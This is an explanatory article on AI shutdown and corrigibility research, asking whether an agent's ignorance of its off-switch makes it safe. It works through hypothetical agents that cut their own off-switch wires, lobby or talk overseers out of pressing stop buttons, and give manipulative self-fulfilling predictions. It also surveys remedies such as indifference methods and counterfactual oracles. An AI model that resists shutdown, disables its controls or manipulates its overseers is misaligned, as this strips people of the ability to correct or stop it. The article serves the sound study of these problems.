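# AI agents that do not know they can be shut down: is their ignorance a safety property?

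## What it means for an agent not to know it can be switched off

An AI agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess engines, warehouse robots, and language models that use a web browser on someone's behalf are all agents, though a chess engine acts only on the board. The people who run such systems normally keep some way to stop them. An off-switch is any such means, physical or in software, such as a red button on a robot's casing, a plug, or a command that ends a process on a server.

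AI safety researchers have worried for nearly two decades that a capable agent would try to keep people from switching it off. This worry assumes that the agent has some idea that it can stop running, and many programs have none. A chess engine, for example, represents only the board, the pieces and the rules. It does not represent its power supply, so no search through chess moves, however deep, will find one that protects the power supply. An agent is unaware if its model of the world does not include the possibility of its own shutdown, damage or alteration.

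Writers disagree about whether that makes the agent safe. Some see its ignorance as a protection, since an agent cannot plan against an event it cannot conceive of. Others would rather have an agent that knows about its off-switch and is designed to ignore it. Still others consider unaware agents a hazard, because such an agent may wreck itself or the equipment people use to watch and stop it. All of them are responding to the same argument about why agents resist shutdown.

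### The argument that an agent will resist shutdown

An agent's world-model predicts the possible results of an action, and how likely each one is, given what the agent has observed so far. If the world-model includes a part that represents the agent itself and the hardware it runs on, that part is its self-model. Many designers also give the agent a reward, a number they want it to make as large as possible, such as one point for every game won. The economists' term "utility" means the same thing here. Since results are seldom certain, the agent ranks its plans by expected reward, which it calculates by multiplying the reward of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A plan with an even chance of ten points or nothing has an expected reward of five, so the agent ranks it below a plan that is certain to earn six.

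Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the argument its standard form. Omohundro (2008) considered a robot whose only purpose is to play chess, and claimed that without special precautions it would resist being turned off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, spelled out the steps. The robot scores each possible future by the games it wins there. A future in which it has been unplugged contains no more games and so scores very low, which makes staying plugged in a subgoal that the robot pursues for the sake of chess. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, the subgoal becomes stopping the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that is only about chess does not penalize murder.

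Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same case with a robot sent out for coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) report the contrary view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless a programmer gives it a wish to preserve itself. They answer with Omohundro's point that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death when death would keep it from its goal.

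Russell's version assumes, with little discussion, that the agent knows it can be switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the longer telling from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, where a sufficiently intelligent machine "will certainly understand" that it fails if someone switches it off before it has finished. In his Scientific American piece, Russell criticizes people who propose simply switching the machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He is probably right about superintelligent machines, but a machine might fail to consider its switch for reasons other than stupidity. For example, a chess engine can beat every human player alive without taking its switch into account.

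### Ten parcels and a guard

In a simple example, a robot delivers one parcel per step for ten steps and earns one point per parcel. After step 5, a guard will toss a coin and, on heads, press an off-switch, ending the robot's day with five parcels delivered. The robot can prevent the shutdown by opening a panel and cutting a wire, but this takes one step, during which it delivers nothing.

Suppose first that the robot is informed, meaning that its world-model contains the guard, the coin and the effect of the switch. If it cuts the wire, it delivers nine parcels for certain. If it leaves the wire alone, it is equally likely to deliver ten or five, an expected 7.5. Since nine is more than 7.5, the informed robot disables its switch.

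An unaware robot has the same reward, planning skill and access to the wire, but its world-model contains no future in which it stops at step 5. It predicts nine parcels if it cuts the wire, which still takes a step, and ten if it doesn't. It therefore leaves the wire alone and keeps delivering, which suits the guard. On average it delivers 7.5 parcels, 2.5 fewer than it predicted and 1.5 fewer than the informed robot.

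Let the day have n steps, let the guard press after step k with probability p, and let disabling the switch take c steps, all of them before the guard's decision. Disabling earns n − c. Leaving the switch alone earns k + (1 − p)(n − k), which simplifies to n − p(n − k). An informed robot therefore disables the switch whenever

p(n − k) > c,

that is, whenever the parcels it expects to lose outnumber the parcels it gives up to prevent the loss. In the example 2.5 is greater than 1. An informed robot does not always resist, then. If the guard's chance of pressing were below 1/5, or if the wire took three steps to cut, it would leave the switch alone because tampering did not pay. The unaware robot makes the same calculation with p at zero, and for it tampering never pays unless it costs nothing. At a cost of exactly zero the two plans tie, and whether it cuts the wire depends on how its program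 breaks ties. It has no regard for the switch as such.

### Four links, and what ignorance leaves in place

The argument for resistance holds only if the agent meets four conditions. First, it must represent shutdown, meaning that its world-model contains futures in which it has stopped and p figures in its predictions. Second, it must predict less reward in those futures, so the n − k missing parcels have to be worth something to it. Third, it must have a means of preventing shutdown, with c small enough to make using it worthwhile. Fourth, it must care about later reward, so that steps beyond k count in the choice it makes now.

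Designers can try to break the chain at any of its four links. Physical containment aims to deny the agent the means to resist, though Russell remarks that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary human beings. Other proposals target the loss the agent predicts from being switched off. Conitzer notes that Russell's conclusion covers only "more or less" any definite objective, and explores an exception. An agent whose primary goal is to be off has no reason to protect itself from the switch, though it may have reasons to do other alarming things, such as making very sure that it stays off.

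Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remove the loss in a subtler way. Their robot aims at whatever benefits the human, does not know exactly what that is, and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it. In the parcel example, suppose the last five parcels are equally likely to do good, worth one point each, or harm, worth minus one each. The robot cannot tell which, but the guard can, and presses the switch only if they would do harm. Cutting the wire in the first step now yields four good parcels followed by five whose average value is zero, for a total of four points. Leaving the wire alone yields five good parcels, and then either five more good ones or a halt, an average of 7.5. This robot knows about its off-switch and has good reason to keep it working. The size of the advantage depends on the guard's judgement. If the guard tosses a coin, the press carries no information, and leaving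 the wire alone is worth five points. That still beats four, but only because the last five parcels are worth nothing on average. If the robot were sure that they do good, the original comparison of nine with 7.5 would return, and it would cut the wire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its objective does best to leave the decision with the human only if that human never decides wrongly.

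Ignorance changes only what the agent represents. The unaware robot would still lose parcels if the guard pressed the switch, it can still reach the wire, and it still counts parcels 6 to 10 in its plans. It lacks only one piece of information needed to resist, and once it learns that, the comparison changes from nine against ten to nine against 7.5. This makes ignorance a weak protection, at least for an agent that can learn.

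An agent also needs little information to steer away from events after which its reward stops. It does not have to understand that it is a machine or have any concept of death. Conitzer cites an experiment on curiosity-driven learning in which agents played video games in search of novelty. Dying only sent them back to the beginning of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the beginning had become too familiar to be worth revisiting. Only a character in the game died, so the experiment does not show an agent resisting its own shutdown, but it does show that a very simple representation can produce this kind of avoidance.

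### The dualistic agent and the anvil

Some agents lack this representation because of the mathematics that defines them. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters in their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as something that nothing in it can change. Emmy is playing real life. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, and they can alter or destroy her. An agent designed like Alexei is called dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it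 as a model of perfect learning. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a dualist that treats its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) as fixed and beyond the reach of anything in the environment.

In a 2008 blog comment that Fox reproduces in *Anvil Problem*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI, running in a real robot, would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive that an outside event might change its own computation. Fox traces this to AIXI's definition. AIXI plans each action on the assumption that it will go on choosing the best action at every later step up to its horizon, even when its hardware is predictably about to break. In a dialogue by Rob Bensinger, preserved in LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, a sceptic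 asks what AIXI would expect to experience just after the anvil lands. The answer is that it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory, or perhaps to see it more clearly with the camera lens out of the way, but would not expect its experience to end. An agent with this problem also cannot conceive of being switched off, so it has no motive to guard its off-switch or to stay clear of it. Hutter and his critics disagree about whether AIXI could nonetheless work out its own fragility from experience.

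### Four conditions that look alike

Talk of agents that "do not know" about shutdown tends to run together four different conditions, and only two of them are ignorance.

An agent may be unable to represent its shutdown. On the critics' reading AIXI is like this, and the chess engine certainly is, since no number of chess positions would teach it the concept of a plug. Other agents could represent shutdown but have not yet learned of it. When Bensinger posted his dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a commenter objected that small children make the anvil mistake too, and that the commenter's own would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' supervision. Bensinger accepted the comparison but replied that what mattered was whether AIXI ever grows up. If it starts without a conception of death and later arrives at one, he said, his criticism of it is very wrong. Omohundro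 would expect a capable agent to learn such things about itself quickly. In a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that any system able to rewrite its own software will want to understand itself in detail before changing anything, and so will have a strong drive to model itself.

In the other two conditions, the agent knows it can be switched off. The first agent knows that the guard may press the switch, but its designers have made it plan as if that will not happen. This is a form of effective disbelief, which means behaving as if an event could never happen, whether or not one knows that it can. The robot can still answer correctly if asked about the guard. The second agent is myopic, so it knows about the switch but does not care what happens beyond a short horizon. If it counts only the parcels of the present step and the next, then cutting the wire at step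 5 gives up one certain parcel to save, on average, half of one.

Caring only about a limited period is different from knowing that one might not survive it, though the two are easily confused. An agent can have either trait without the other. In Bensinger's dialogue, the defender of AIXI proposes that an agent which ignores all reward after a certain date is as good as mortal. The reply is that the programmer fixes that date in advance, while an accident can destroy the agent on any day before it.

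All four robots leave the guard's switch alone, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them deliver parcels. Their differences appear when the guard gives each one a notice explaining the switch and the coin. The comparisons below are in parcels, and the myopic robot's is made at step 5 over its two-step horizon.

| Condition | Is shutdown in the world-model? | Disable v. leave alone, before the notice | After the notice |
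|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent shutdown | No, and it has no place there | 9 v. 10: leaves it | 9 v. 10: leaves it |
| Has not yet learned of it | No, but it could be | 9 v. 10: leaves it | 9 v. 7.5: disables it |
| Knows, plans as if it will not happen | Yes | 9 v. 10: leaves it | 9 v. 10: leaves it |
| Knows, does not care beyond two steps | Yes | 1 v. 1.5: leaves it | 1 v. 1.5: leaves it |

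If a robot has not yet learned that it can be shut down, reading a notice that it can be may undo its good behaviour. A robot that cannot represent shutdown is unaffected by the notice, but the same limitation prevents it from understanding a warning that a falling anvil could destroy it.

Real systems can also be in several of these conditions at once, because most have more than one off-switch. A delivery robot might know about the red button on its back because it has experienced the effects, but not know that an engineer in another building can end its program by typing a command.

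## The view that a system without a self-model cannot plan against shutdown

The case for ignorance as a protection is short. A system that cannot represent its own shutdown has nothing to plan against.

Designers have to do very little to make an agent safe in this way. Most other ways to keep an agent stoppable depend on what the agent wants. In principle, people could build an agent that always does as they wish, including stopping when they want it to. But Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that this has proved difficult so far. Human preferences are complicated, and engineers produce the most capable systems by automated trial and error, with little idea of what goes on inside the result. With an unaware system, nobody has to agree on the right values or trust its motives, because no motive can make it guard a switch it doesn't know exists. Greater skill makes no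 difference either, as with the chess engine.

### MuZero and Robot

The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. His example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He thinks it fairly safe to say that MuZero does not know people could shut it down and could not prevent them, so its preferences, if it has any, make no difference to whether it is shutdownable. The same explanation fits many programs that people switch off every day without difficulty, from spam filters to route planners. It also fits programs that learn. DeepMind did not give MuZero the rules of chess, and the program builds its own model of a game by playing it, but that model covers only the game.

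Thornley contrasts MuZero with an imagined agent called Robot, which knows that people could shut it down and may be able to disable its own off-switch. The two differ in both knowledge and means, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. If MuZero's model included a full description of its power supply, MuZero would still be safe to switch off, because it can only make moves in a game. The unaware delivery robot is a harder test, because it can reach the wire at any time and only its ignorance keeps it from cutting the wire. MuZero's good behaviour is weak evidence about a system like that.

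Thornley's First Theorem does not apply to an agent that is unaware it can be shut down. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes that someone will press the button with probability g if it leaves the button alone, with a lower probability f if it tries to prevent a press, and with a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. Given some technical conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. Because these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, an unaware agent gives a press a probability of zero whatever it does, so it cannot meet the theorem's condition that f is lower than g.

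Thornley does not offer agents' ignorance of shutdown as a solution. He writes that the leading labs are trying to create agents that understand the wider world, and are connecting them to robot limbs, web browsers and channels for talking to people. Agents that understood the wider world would know they could be shut down, and these connections would give them the means to resist. He adds that if engineers can make agents shutdownable only by making them less useful, developers may choose the useful ones.

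Even where the protection holds, it only rules out plans whose purpose is to keep the system running. An unaware system may still have bad goals. For example, an unaware program that manages a company's payments could be paying the wrong people, and its owners would then need to shut it down. The system may also break its off-switch by accident while doing something else.

### A system that knows the world but not itself

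MuZero has no representation of its off switch because it models only its games. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wanted a system that would know a great deal about the world without knowing that it was part of it. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes presented the post as preliminary brainstorming, but it is detailed enough for readers to find the idea's weak points.

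The system first receives data about the world, such as everything on the internet, and learns to predict pieces of it that the training program has hidden. This is self-supervised learning, the method used to train GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that is one of Byrnes's examples. He rules out reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards, because such a system has a special concept of its own actions.

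The world-model produced by this training must not specially mark any item as the system itself, a part of it, or one of its effects. This is what Byrnes means by having no concept of "me", though the system can still know many facts about the machine it runs on. For example, a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico may learn from news reports that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, and it could even predict that the project will close next year. It will not conclude that it is that project, because nothing in its world-model corresponds to "itself". Byrnes contends that no number of third-person facts adds up to a first-person view, and he compares this to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

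A system without a self-model does not know that it has inputs or outputs, so people cannot ask it a question and rely on its intelligence to interpret it. Instead, ordinary interface code has to search the system's world-model for answers. To find a cure for cancer, the code searches for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy. The program writes this to disk and stops, and people try the therapies themselves.

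Repeated questions cause a complication. If the system keeps reading the news after its first success, it will read about a famous oracle in Mexico and model it like anything else, perhaps from its own source code. When asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it may predict that the scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle, and then predict the oracle's reply. If it wrongly believed that the oracle was manipulative, it would predict a manipulative reply and so produce one. Byrnes thought such a specific mistake extremely unlikely, but as a precaution he suggested asking for a cure invented by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

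Byrnes therefore ruled out self-preservation, deception and the rest of Omohundro's drives. The failures he could imagine were omissions. The system might describe a cure without mentioning that the cure would later cause a plague, because nobody had asked about that. He proposed to handle this by asking follow-up questions, on the theory that the answers might be imperfect but would not be designed to mislead.

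Byrnes limited the proposal in a footnote. He wrote that if someone tried to make a self-unaware agent, it would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model, with results that are hard to predict, unless there was a trick he had not thought of. So even at his most confident, he did not offer the proposal as a safeguard for agents such as warehouse robots or web-browsing assistants.

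### Chance, reinforcement and foresight

One commenter on the post suggested that a system would stay unaware if its data contained no trace of its own influence, but doubted that anyone could arrange this. The commenter had worked at a company that sold advertising insights and had anonymized its customer data to the European legal standard, yet staff later found that they could still narrow any record down to about three people.

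Byrnes replied that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer events on purpose. One is self-knowledge, such as a record in its world-model that it has just written a zero to a certain memory register. The other is knowledge of consequences, such as the fact that programmers read the register and change their behaviour. Scrubbing the data aims to cut off knowledge of consequences, which Byrnes agreed was very hard. He proposed cutting off self-knowledge instead. He saw this as a hardware and software design problem, like those in computer security, and hoped that programmers could label some variables as being about the world and others as being about the system, then prove that the two never mix. Information could still leak through a race condition, for example, in which a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first. That result can carry information about the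 physical machine into the world-model.

Byrnes also distinguished three ways a system might come to protect itself. It might do something self-preserving by chance, no more often than it does anything else. It might do so by chance at first and then regularly because it worked, which is how evolution shapes a population of bacteria. Or it might do so from the start because it foresaw the result, as people do. He placed his oracle at the level of chance and dangerous AI systems at the level of foresight.

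Reinforcement learning is the difficult case for this view, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose its program learns by trial and error over many days, repeating whatever came before high scores, and the days on which the guard stopped it count in the learning. On a few mornings the robot snags the wire by accident, loses a step, and delivers nine parcels. On other days it delivers ten or five, an average of 7.5. Because snagging the wire goes with 1.5 extra parcels, the program makes the movement more frequent until the robot cuts the wire every morning, even though nothing in the program represents the guard or the switch.

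A running program always has physical side effects, and later in the exchange Byrnes conceded that those which happen to work can become regular with or without a world-model. He then made the weaker claim that only foresight is unusually dangerous. On that view, ignorance gives less protection than the post had claimed, because an unaware system can still acquire the habit of resisting shutdown, though it cannot invent a new way to resist when someone tries to shut it down.

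### What the commenters disputed

The most damaging objection came from a commenter who accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from the usual problems with agents, but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this". A system that predicts the world will often predict it better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for accuracy may produce the knowledge Byrnes wanted to keep out. The commenter expected a successor of GPT-2 to form a self-model, and expected the same of Byrnes's third example, an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, which sounded to the commenter like a description of a human being.

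Byrnes's remaining example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. The commenter thought it might be unaware, but only for the odd reason that the method is too complex for any computer to run and so is not among its own hypotheses. Byrnes answered that a self-model does not have to be perfect. A system could believe that it is a predictive model, presumably running on some hardware, and then search the news to find out which hardware. He wanted to exclude that belief. He later withdrew the example because the method selects some predictive program, and it is not obvious whether that program would contain a self-model. He also withdrew the post's claim that any system that computes a fixed output from its inputs is self-unaware.

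Byrnes did offer one procedure that would make a system self-unaware by construction. Engineers would define a vast collection of possible world-models, none of which represents the system itself, and a simple controller would test each one against the data and keep the best predictor. He called this possible but not realistic. Developers don't build language models by choosing from a collection of models with a known form. The exchange did not resolve the commenter's point that no one could tell in advance whether a trained system would be self-unaware, and Byrnes agreed with most of it.

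Other commenters doubted that unawareness would be enough even if someone achieved it. One pointed out that evolution has no awareness, yet has filled the world with things that keep it going. Another imagined many competing prediction projects. Those whose answers made people want to keep them running would survive, and over the years the survivors would lean further that way without any of them intending it. Byrnes replied that engineers also copy the features they like from one camera to the next, and nobody worries much about that. His reply is fair for the training he proposed, since a few projects surviving over several years is weak selection compared with the evolution of bacteria, and training on stored data does not reward staying switched on. The reply would be much weaker for a system whose training does reward it, as the delivery robot's does.

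Byrnes then asked for a scenario in which an unaware system causes a global catastrophe. The commenter who had raised evolution described a program built only to fill computer memory with zeros. It fills its own memory, then stumbles on a security flaw that lets it fill other programs' memory too. Next it stumbles on the network connection, floods other computers with requests because the replies contain zeros, and eventually generates enough radiation to kill everything on Earth. The commenter admitted that the story needs a lot of luck, and the last steps need so much that they are hard to take seriously. The commenter also recalled, without giving a reference, a program that learned to win a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine could not run, although it had no information about them. That is a much more believable result of reinforcement without foresight.

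Another commenter thought Byrnes had picked the wrong property. The commenter argued that a system is dangerous if it chooses actions by their predicted consequences, which requires a world-model in which it can try out different actions of its own. Storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" would not give a system that ability, and a system with that ability would be an agent whether or not it stored the sentence. Byrnes found this reasonable, but he was unsure what would happen when a model-builder included itself in its models, and he still preferred a property that engineers might verify without understanding everything else in the system. The commenter also expected that if anyone built a powerful model of the entire world, someone would very soon use it to build an agent. Byrnes did not dispute that people would be tempted to, but he hoped that an oracle able to invent technology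 would be enough to move on to other solutions.

Byrnes has since dropped the oracle proposal. In August 2019 he superseded it with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which described the oracle as a rather extreme example of a more general approach. He later added a note that he was no longer excited about that direction either. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, published the same month, described how a pure predictor could go wrong. If people use it where its outputs affect its later inputs, and it builds those interactions into its world-model, it can start to give manipulative answers instead of plain predictions. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that the oracle piece "wasn't a great post" and credited the commenters with correcting him.

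### Oracles that are blind to the effects of their answers

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) examined the same property through its consequences. They were worried about predictions that come true because people read them. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, but a predicted fall would also have come true because people would have sold. A prediction that makes itself true in this way is a fixed point.

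An oracle with several fixed points must choose between them, and accuracy is a bad guide. In one of Hudson and Treutlein's examples, announcing an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of B brings about exactly those chances, and so does announcing 30 and 70. A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The expected score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50, for the first announcement, and 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, about −0.61, for the second. An oracle that maximises its expected score will therefore announce 80 per cent, which makes A 80 per cent likely, although nobody asked it to favour A. The expected score is higher when the outcome is more certain, and Hudson and Treutlein note that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

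The same incentives can give an oracle a preference about being shut down. An oracle that aims to maximize the total accuracy of all the predictions it will ever make does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, which shutdown would end. One that aims to minimize its total inaccuracy does best if it receives no more questions.

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it takes no account of any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so for it there is only one correct answer. It may have an accurate model of the machine it runs on, like Byrnes's system in Mexico, provided it does not connect that machine with the prediction it is making. An oracle that does not know it exists is always consequence-blind, but a consequence-blind oracle might know that it exists and not realise that its choice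 of answer changes anything.

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a fully consequence-blind oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to structure training to make it more likely. If engineers train an oracle on historical records, none of the records contains a case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. An oracle that would ignore its influence and one that would exploit it therefore make the same predictions in training and get the same score. The equal scores don't settle which kind training will produce, and Hudson and Treutlein give some reasons for hope. Reporting honest probabilities is simpler than working out which report will score best, and the extra work doesn't improve the oracle's training score. They also find it plausible that an oracle would by default optimize only its current prediction. But once people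 start using the oracle and engineers train it on what happens next, the records include outcomes that its earlier answers influenced, and training on them can favour self-fulfilling predictions.

One remedy, which Byrnes wanted, is to keep the system's knowledge of itself out of its world-model. Hudson and Treutlein prefer this for safety, citing his argument that a system is much easier to keep from harming the world if it does not realise it can affect the world. They also explain that this is hard to do. Engineers would have to find and remove the part of a trained network that holds its conception of itself, which needs much better tools for reading networks than they had, or censor the training data until the system could not work out that it exists. Even the fact that machines can make predictions might give it away, and removing facts thoroughly may make the system worse at its job.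 The public internet contains a lot of text about language models, and tests of self-knowledge in models trained on it suggest that they do pick up such clues.

Byrnes's way of phrasing questions has held up better than his hopes for unawareness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) treats large language models as predictive models of the world and looks for ways to use them safely by carefully choosing the conditions under which they predict. This is close to Byrnes's idea of asking for a cure found by people with no AI oracle. The paper does not assume that this approach is safe, and it warns of several problems that could be fatal.

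Another remedy changes what the oracle predicts and leaves its knowledge alone. It builds on the counterfactual oracle, a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The operators occasionally pick a prediction at random, keep it hidden until the outcome is known, and train the oracle only on those cases. The oracle learns to predict as though nobody will read its answer, even though it may understand that people do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, reports that the idea also works for a plain sequence predictor that has no utility function. Hudson and Treutlein think this remedy is much easier to implement than removing the oracle's knowledge of itself, though they find gaps in it. When an answer is hidden, people who need it will rephrase the question and ask again, which lets the prediction's influence back into the training data. If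 two companies each run such an oracle, each oracle ignores its own influence but takes account of the other's published answers, so together they can still settle on a self-fulfilling prediction.

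## The view that an agent should plan as if its off-switch will not be used

Not telling an agent about its off-switch works only until the agent finds it. Koen Holtman, who designs stop buttons for hypothetical advanced agents, argues that it is difficult to keep a reasonably curious agent from finding the switch. Safety then depends on whether the agent tries to stop people from using it. Holtman agrees that it is easy to design an agent that would, but he thinks thought experiments about AI safety tend to assume that every advanced agent would. He and several others have looked for designs in which the agent can know all about its switch and still plan as if nobody will use it.

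This idea is sometimes called ignorance. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list three ways to counter an agent's tendency to protect itself. One is indifference, which changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by preventing shutdown. Another is uncertainty about the goal, the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The third is ignorance. An agent is ignorant in this sense if it behaves as if it were certain that it would not be shut down or have its software changed. Because the definition is about behaviour, it covers both a chess engine that has no concept of shutdown and a robot that can describe its off-switch in detail but ignores it when planning.

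### Treating the press as impossible

Everitt and colleagues remark that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove this for effective disbelief in an event Z. Suppose Z is a coin landing heads. An agent that is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that thinks the coin is fair will place the same bets if it receives one fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whether or not it has lost its bet, because its bet then affects its reward only when the coin lands tails.

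Their Theorem 13 generalises this. Let R be the reward an agent collects over a whole run, and P(Z) the probability that Z happens at some point in the run. For each plan, let E be the expected value of R in the runs where Z does not happen. An agent that believes Z is impossible strikes out all the runs that contain Z and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to one, so it scores each plan by E alone. Now take an agent that has accurate beliefs but receives a constant c instead of R whenever Z happens. It scores each plan by

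P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E.

If P(Z) is the same for every plan, the first term adds the same amount to every score, and the factor (1 − P(Z)) multiplies every E by the same positive number. Neither changes the ranking of the plans, so both agents choose the same one. The theorem therefore requires Z to be unriggable, meaning that the agent cannot change the probability of Z.

In the parcel example, Z is the guard's press. Suppose the guard tosses his coin and presses on heads whether or not the wire is intact, and the robot receives c for the day whenever he presses. If the robot leaves the wire alone, it expects 0.5c + 0.5 × 10 = 0.5c + 5. If it cuts the wire, it expects 0.5c + 0.5 × 9 = 0.5c + 4.5. Leaving the wire alone is better by half a point whatever the value of c, even though the robot knows about the guard, the coin and the wire.

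Effective disbelief has uses beyond off-switches. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Staff check the age of one visitor in a hundred, chosen at random, and penalise the robot for mistakes. The robot earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so its best plan is to give everyone a wristband. This earns it about 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. Designers can fix this by making the robot's reward count only when staff check the visitor. The robot then behaves as if staff checked everyone, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough, although it knows that staff check only one in a hundred.

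The method has two drawbacks when Z is a shutdown. First, the constant c replaces the reward for the whole day, including the reward for the five parcels the robot delivers before the press. If the guard announced in the morning that he was certain to press the switch, every plan would earn c and the robot would have no reason to deliver anything. Second, the robot leaves the causes of the press out of its planning. If the guard presses the switch whenever a child walks into the aisle, a robot that plans as if he will never press it also plans as if no child will ever walk into the aisle.

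### When the agent can influence the people with the switch

An agent can't rig a coin toss, but people usually press an off-switch because of something the agent is doing, and the agent can change what it does or what they see of it. Suppose the parcel robot can use one step to talk the guard out of tossing his coin. It would then earn nine points for certain, compared with an average of 0.5c + 5 for leaving him alone, so it talks him out of it if c is less than 8. If it can also provoke him into pressing the switch, it collects c for certain, so it provokes him if c is more than 10. The robot leaves the guard alone only if c is between 8 and 10. If talking to him took no steps, c would have to be exactly 10, which is what the robot earns on an uninterrupted day.

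*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that influences people in this way. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and predicts the results of its actions perfectly. It earns two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car. If nobody interferes, the public decides at the end of step 6 that petrol cars must go and presses a button. After that, the agent loses two points for each petrol car. In any step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

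The agent always switched to electric cars once people had pressed the button, but it lobbied to delay the press at every level of lobbying power above zero. Delaying the press by one step gains the agent ten points, because ten cars earn two points each instead of one, while a step of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car. When a step of lobbying could delay the press by five steps, the agent lobbied about once every five steps and people never pressed the button.

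One possible fix is to make the agent's prospects equally good before and after the press. Holtman varied the reward for electric cars built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. At exactly 2, it did not lobby. This reward of 2 corresponds to a c of 10 in the parcel example. But the designers would have to get this number right before starting the agent, because if people set it at the time of the press, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the number too.

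Holtman, building on an idea of Armstrong's, has the agent compute the balance itself when someone presses the button. The agent receives a one-off payment equal to the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the reward it expects now that somebody has. In the parcel example, the robot would receive five points for the five parcels it can no longer deliver. Leaving the wire alone would then be worth ten points whether the coin lands heads or tails, and cutting it would be worth nine. In the car factory, Holtman compared the agent's behaviour with and without this payment at five levels of lobbying power. With the payment, it built petrol cars for six steps at every level, did not lobby, and switched to electric cars after the press. Because the payment depends on what the agent stands to lose at that moment, the method does not require the press to be unriggable,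 and the robot keeps the points it has already earned.

The simulations also show a drawback of planning this way. In one run, the agent stopped production in step 6 to build a faster petrol-car line, even though people were about to press the button and it would never use the line. The agent could predict the press exactly, but it ignored that prediction when deciding what to invest in.

The compensating reward also cancels only the agent's interest in the change of reward. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself, and varied how doing so affected production. The agent did neither when both actions reduced that step's output by one per cent, did one or the other when they increased it by one per cent, and was indifferent when they made no difference. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that interfering with it takes substantial resources. For example, an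 operations centre could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and it would usually do better using those resources to build cars.

### Learning in the real world and planning in an edited one

A reward that cancels a loss is hard to reason about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed a more transparent method, which edits the world model the agent uses to plan.

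The agent acts in what Holtman calls the learning world, which is normally the real one. It records what happens after each action and uses the record to learn a function that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. At each time step, it uses this function to construct a planning world, a projection of the future from the present state. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the planning world and takes that plan's first action in the real world. A counterfactual planner deliberately makes the projection inaccurate in one chosen respect, whereas an ordinary planner makes it as accurate as it can.

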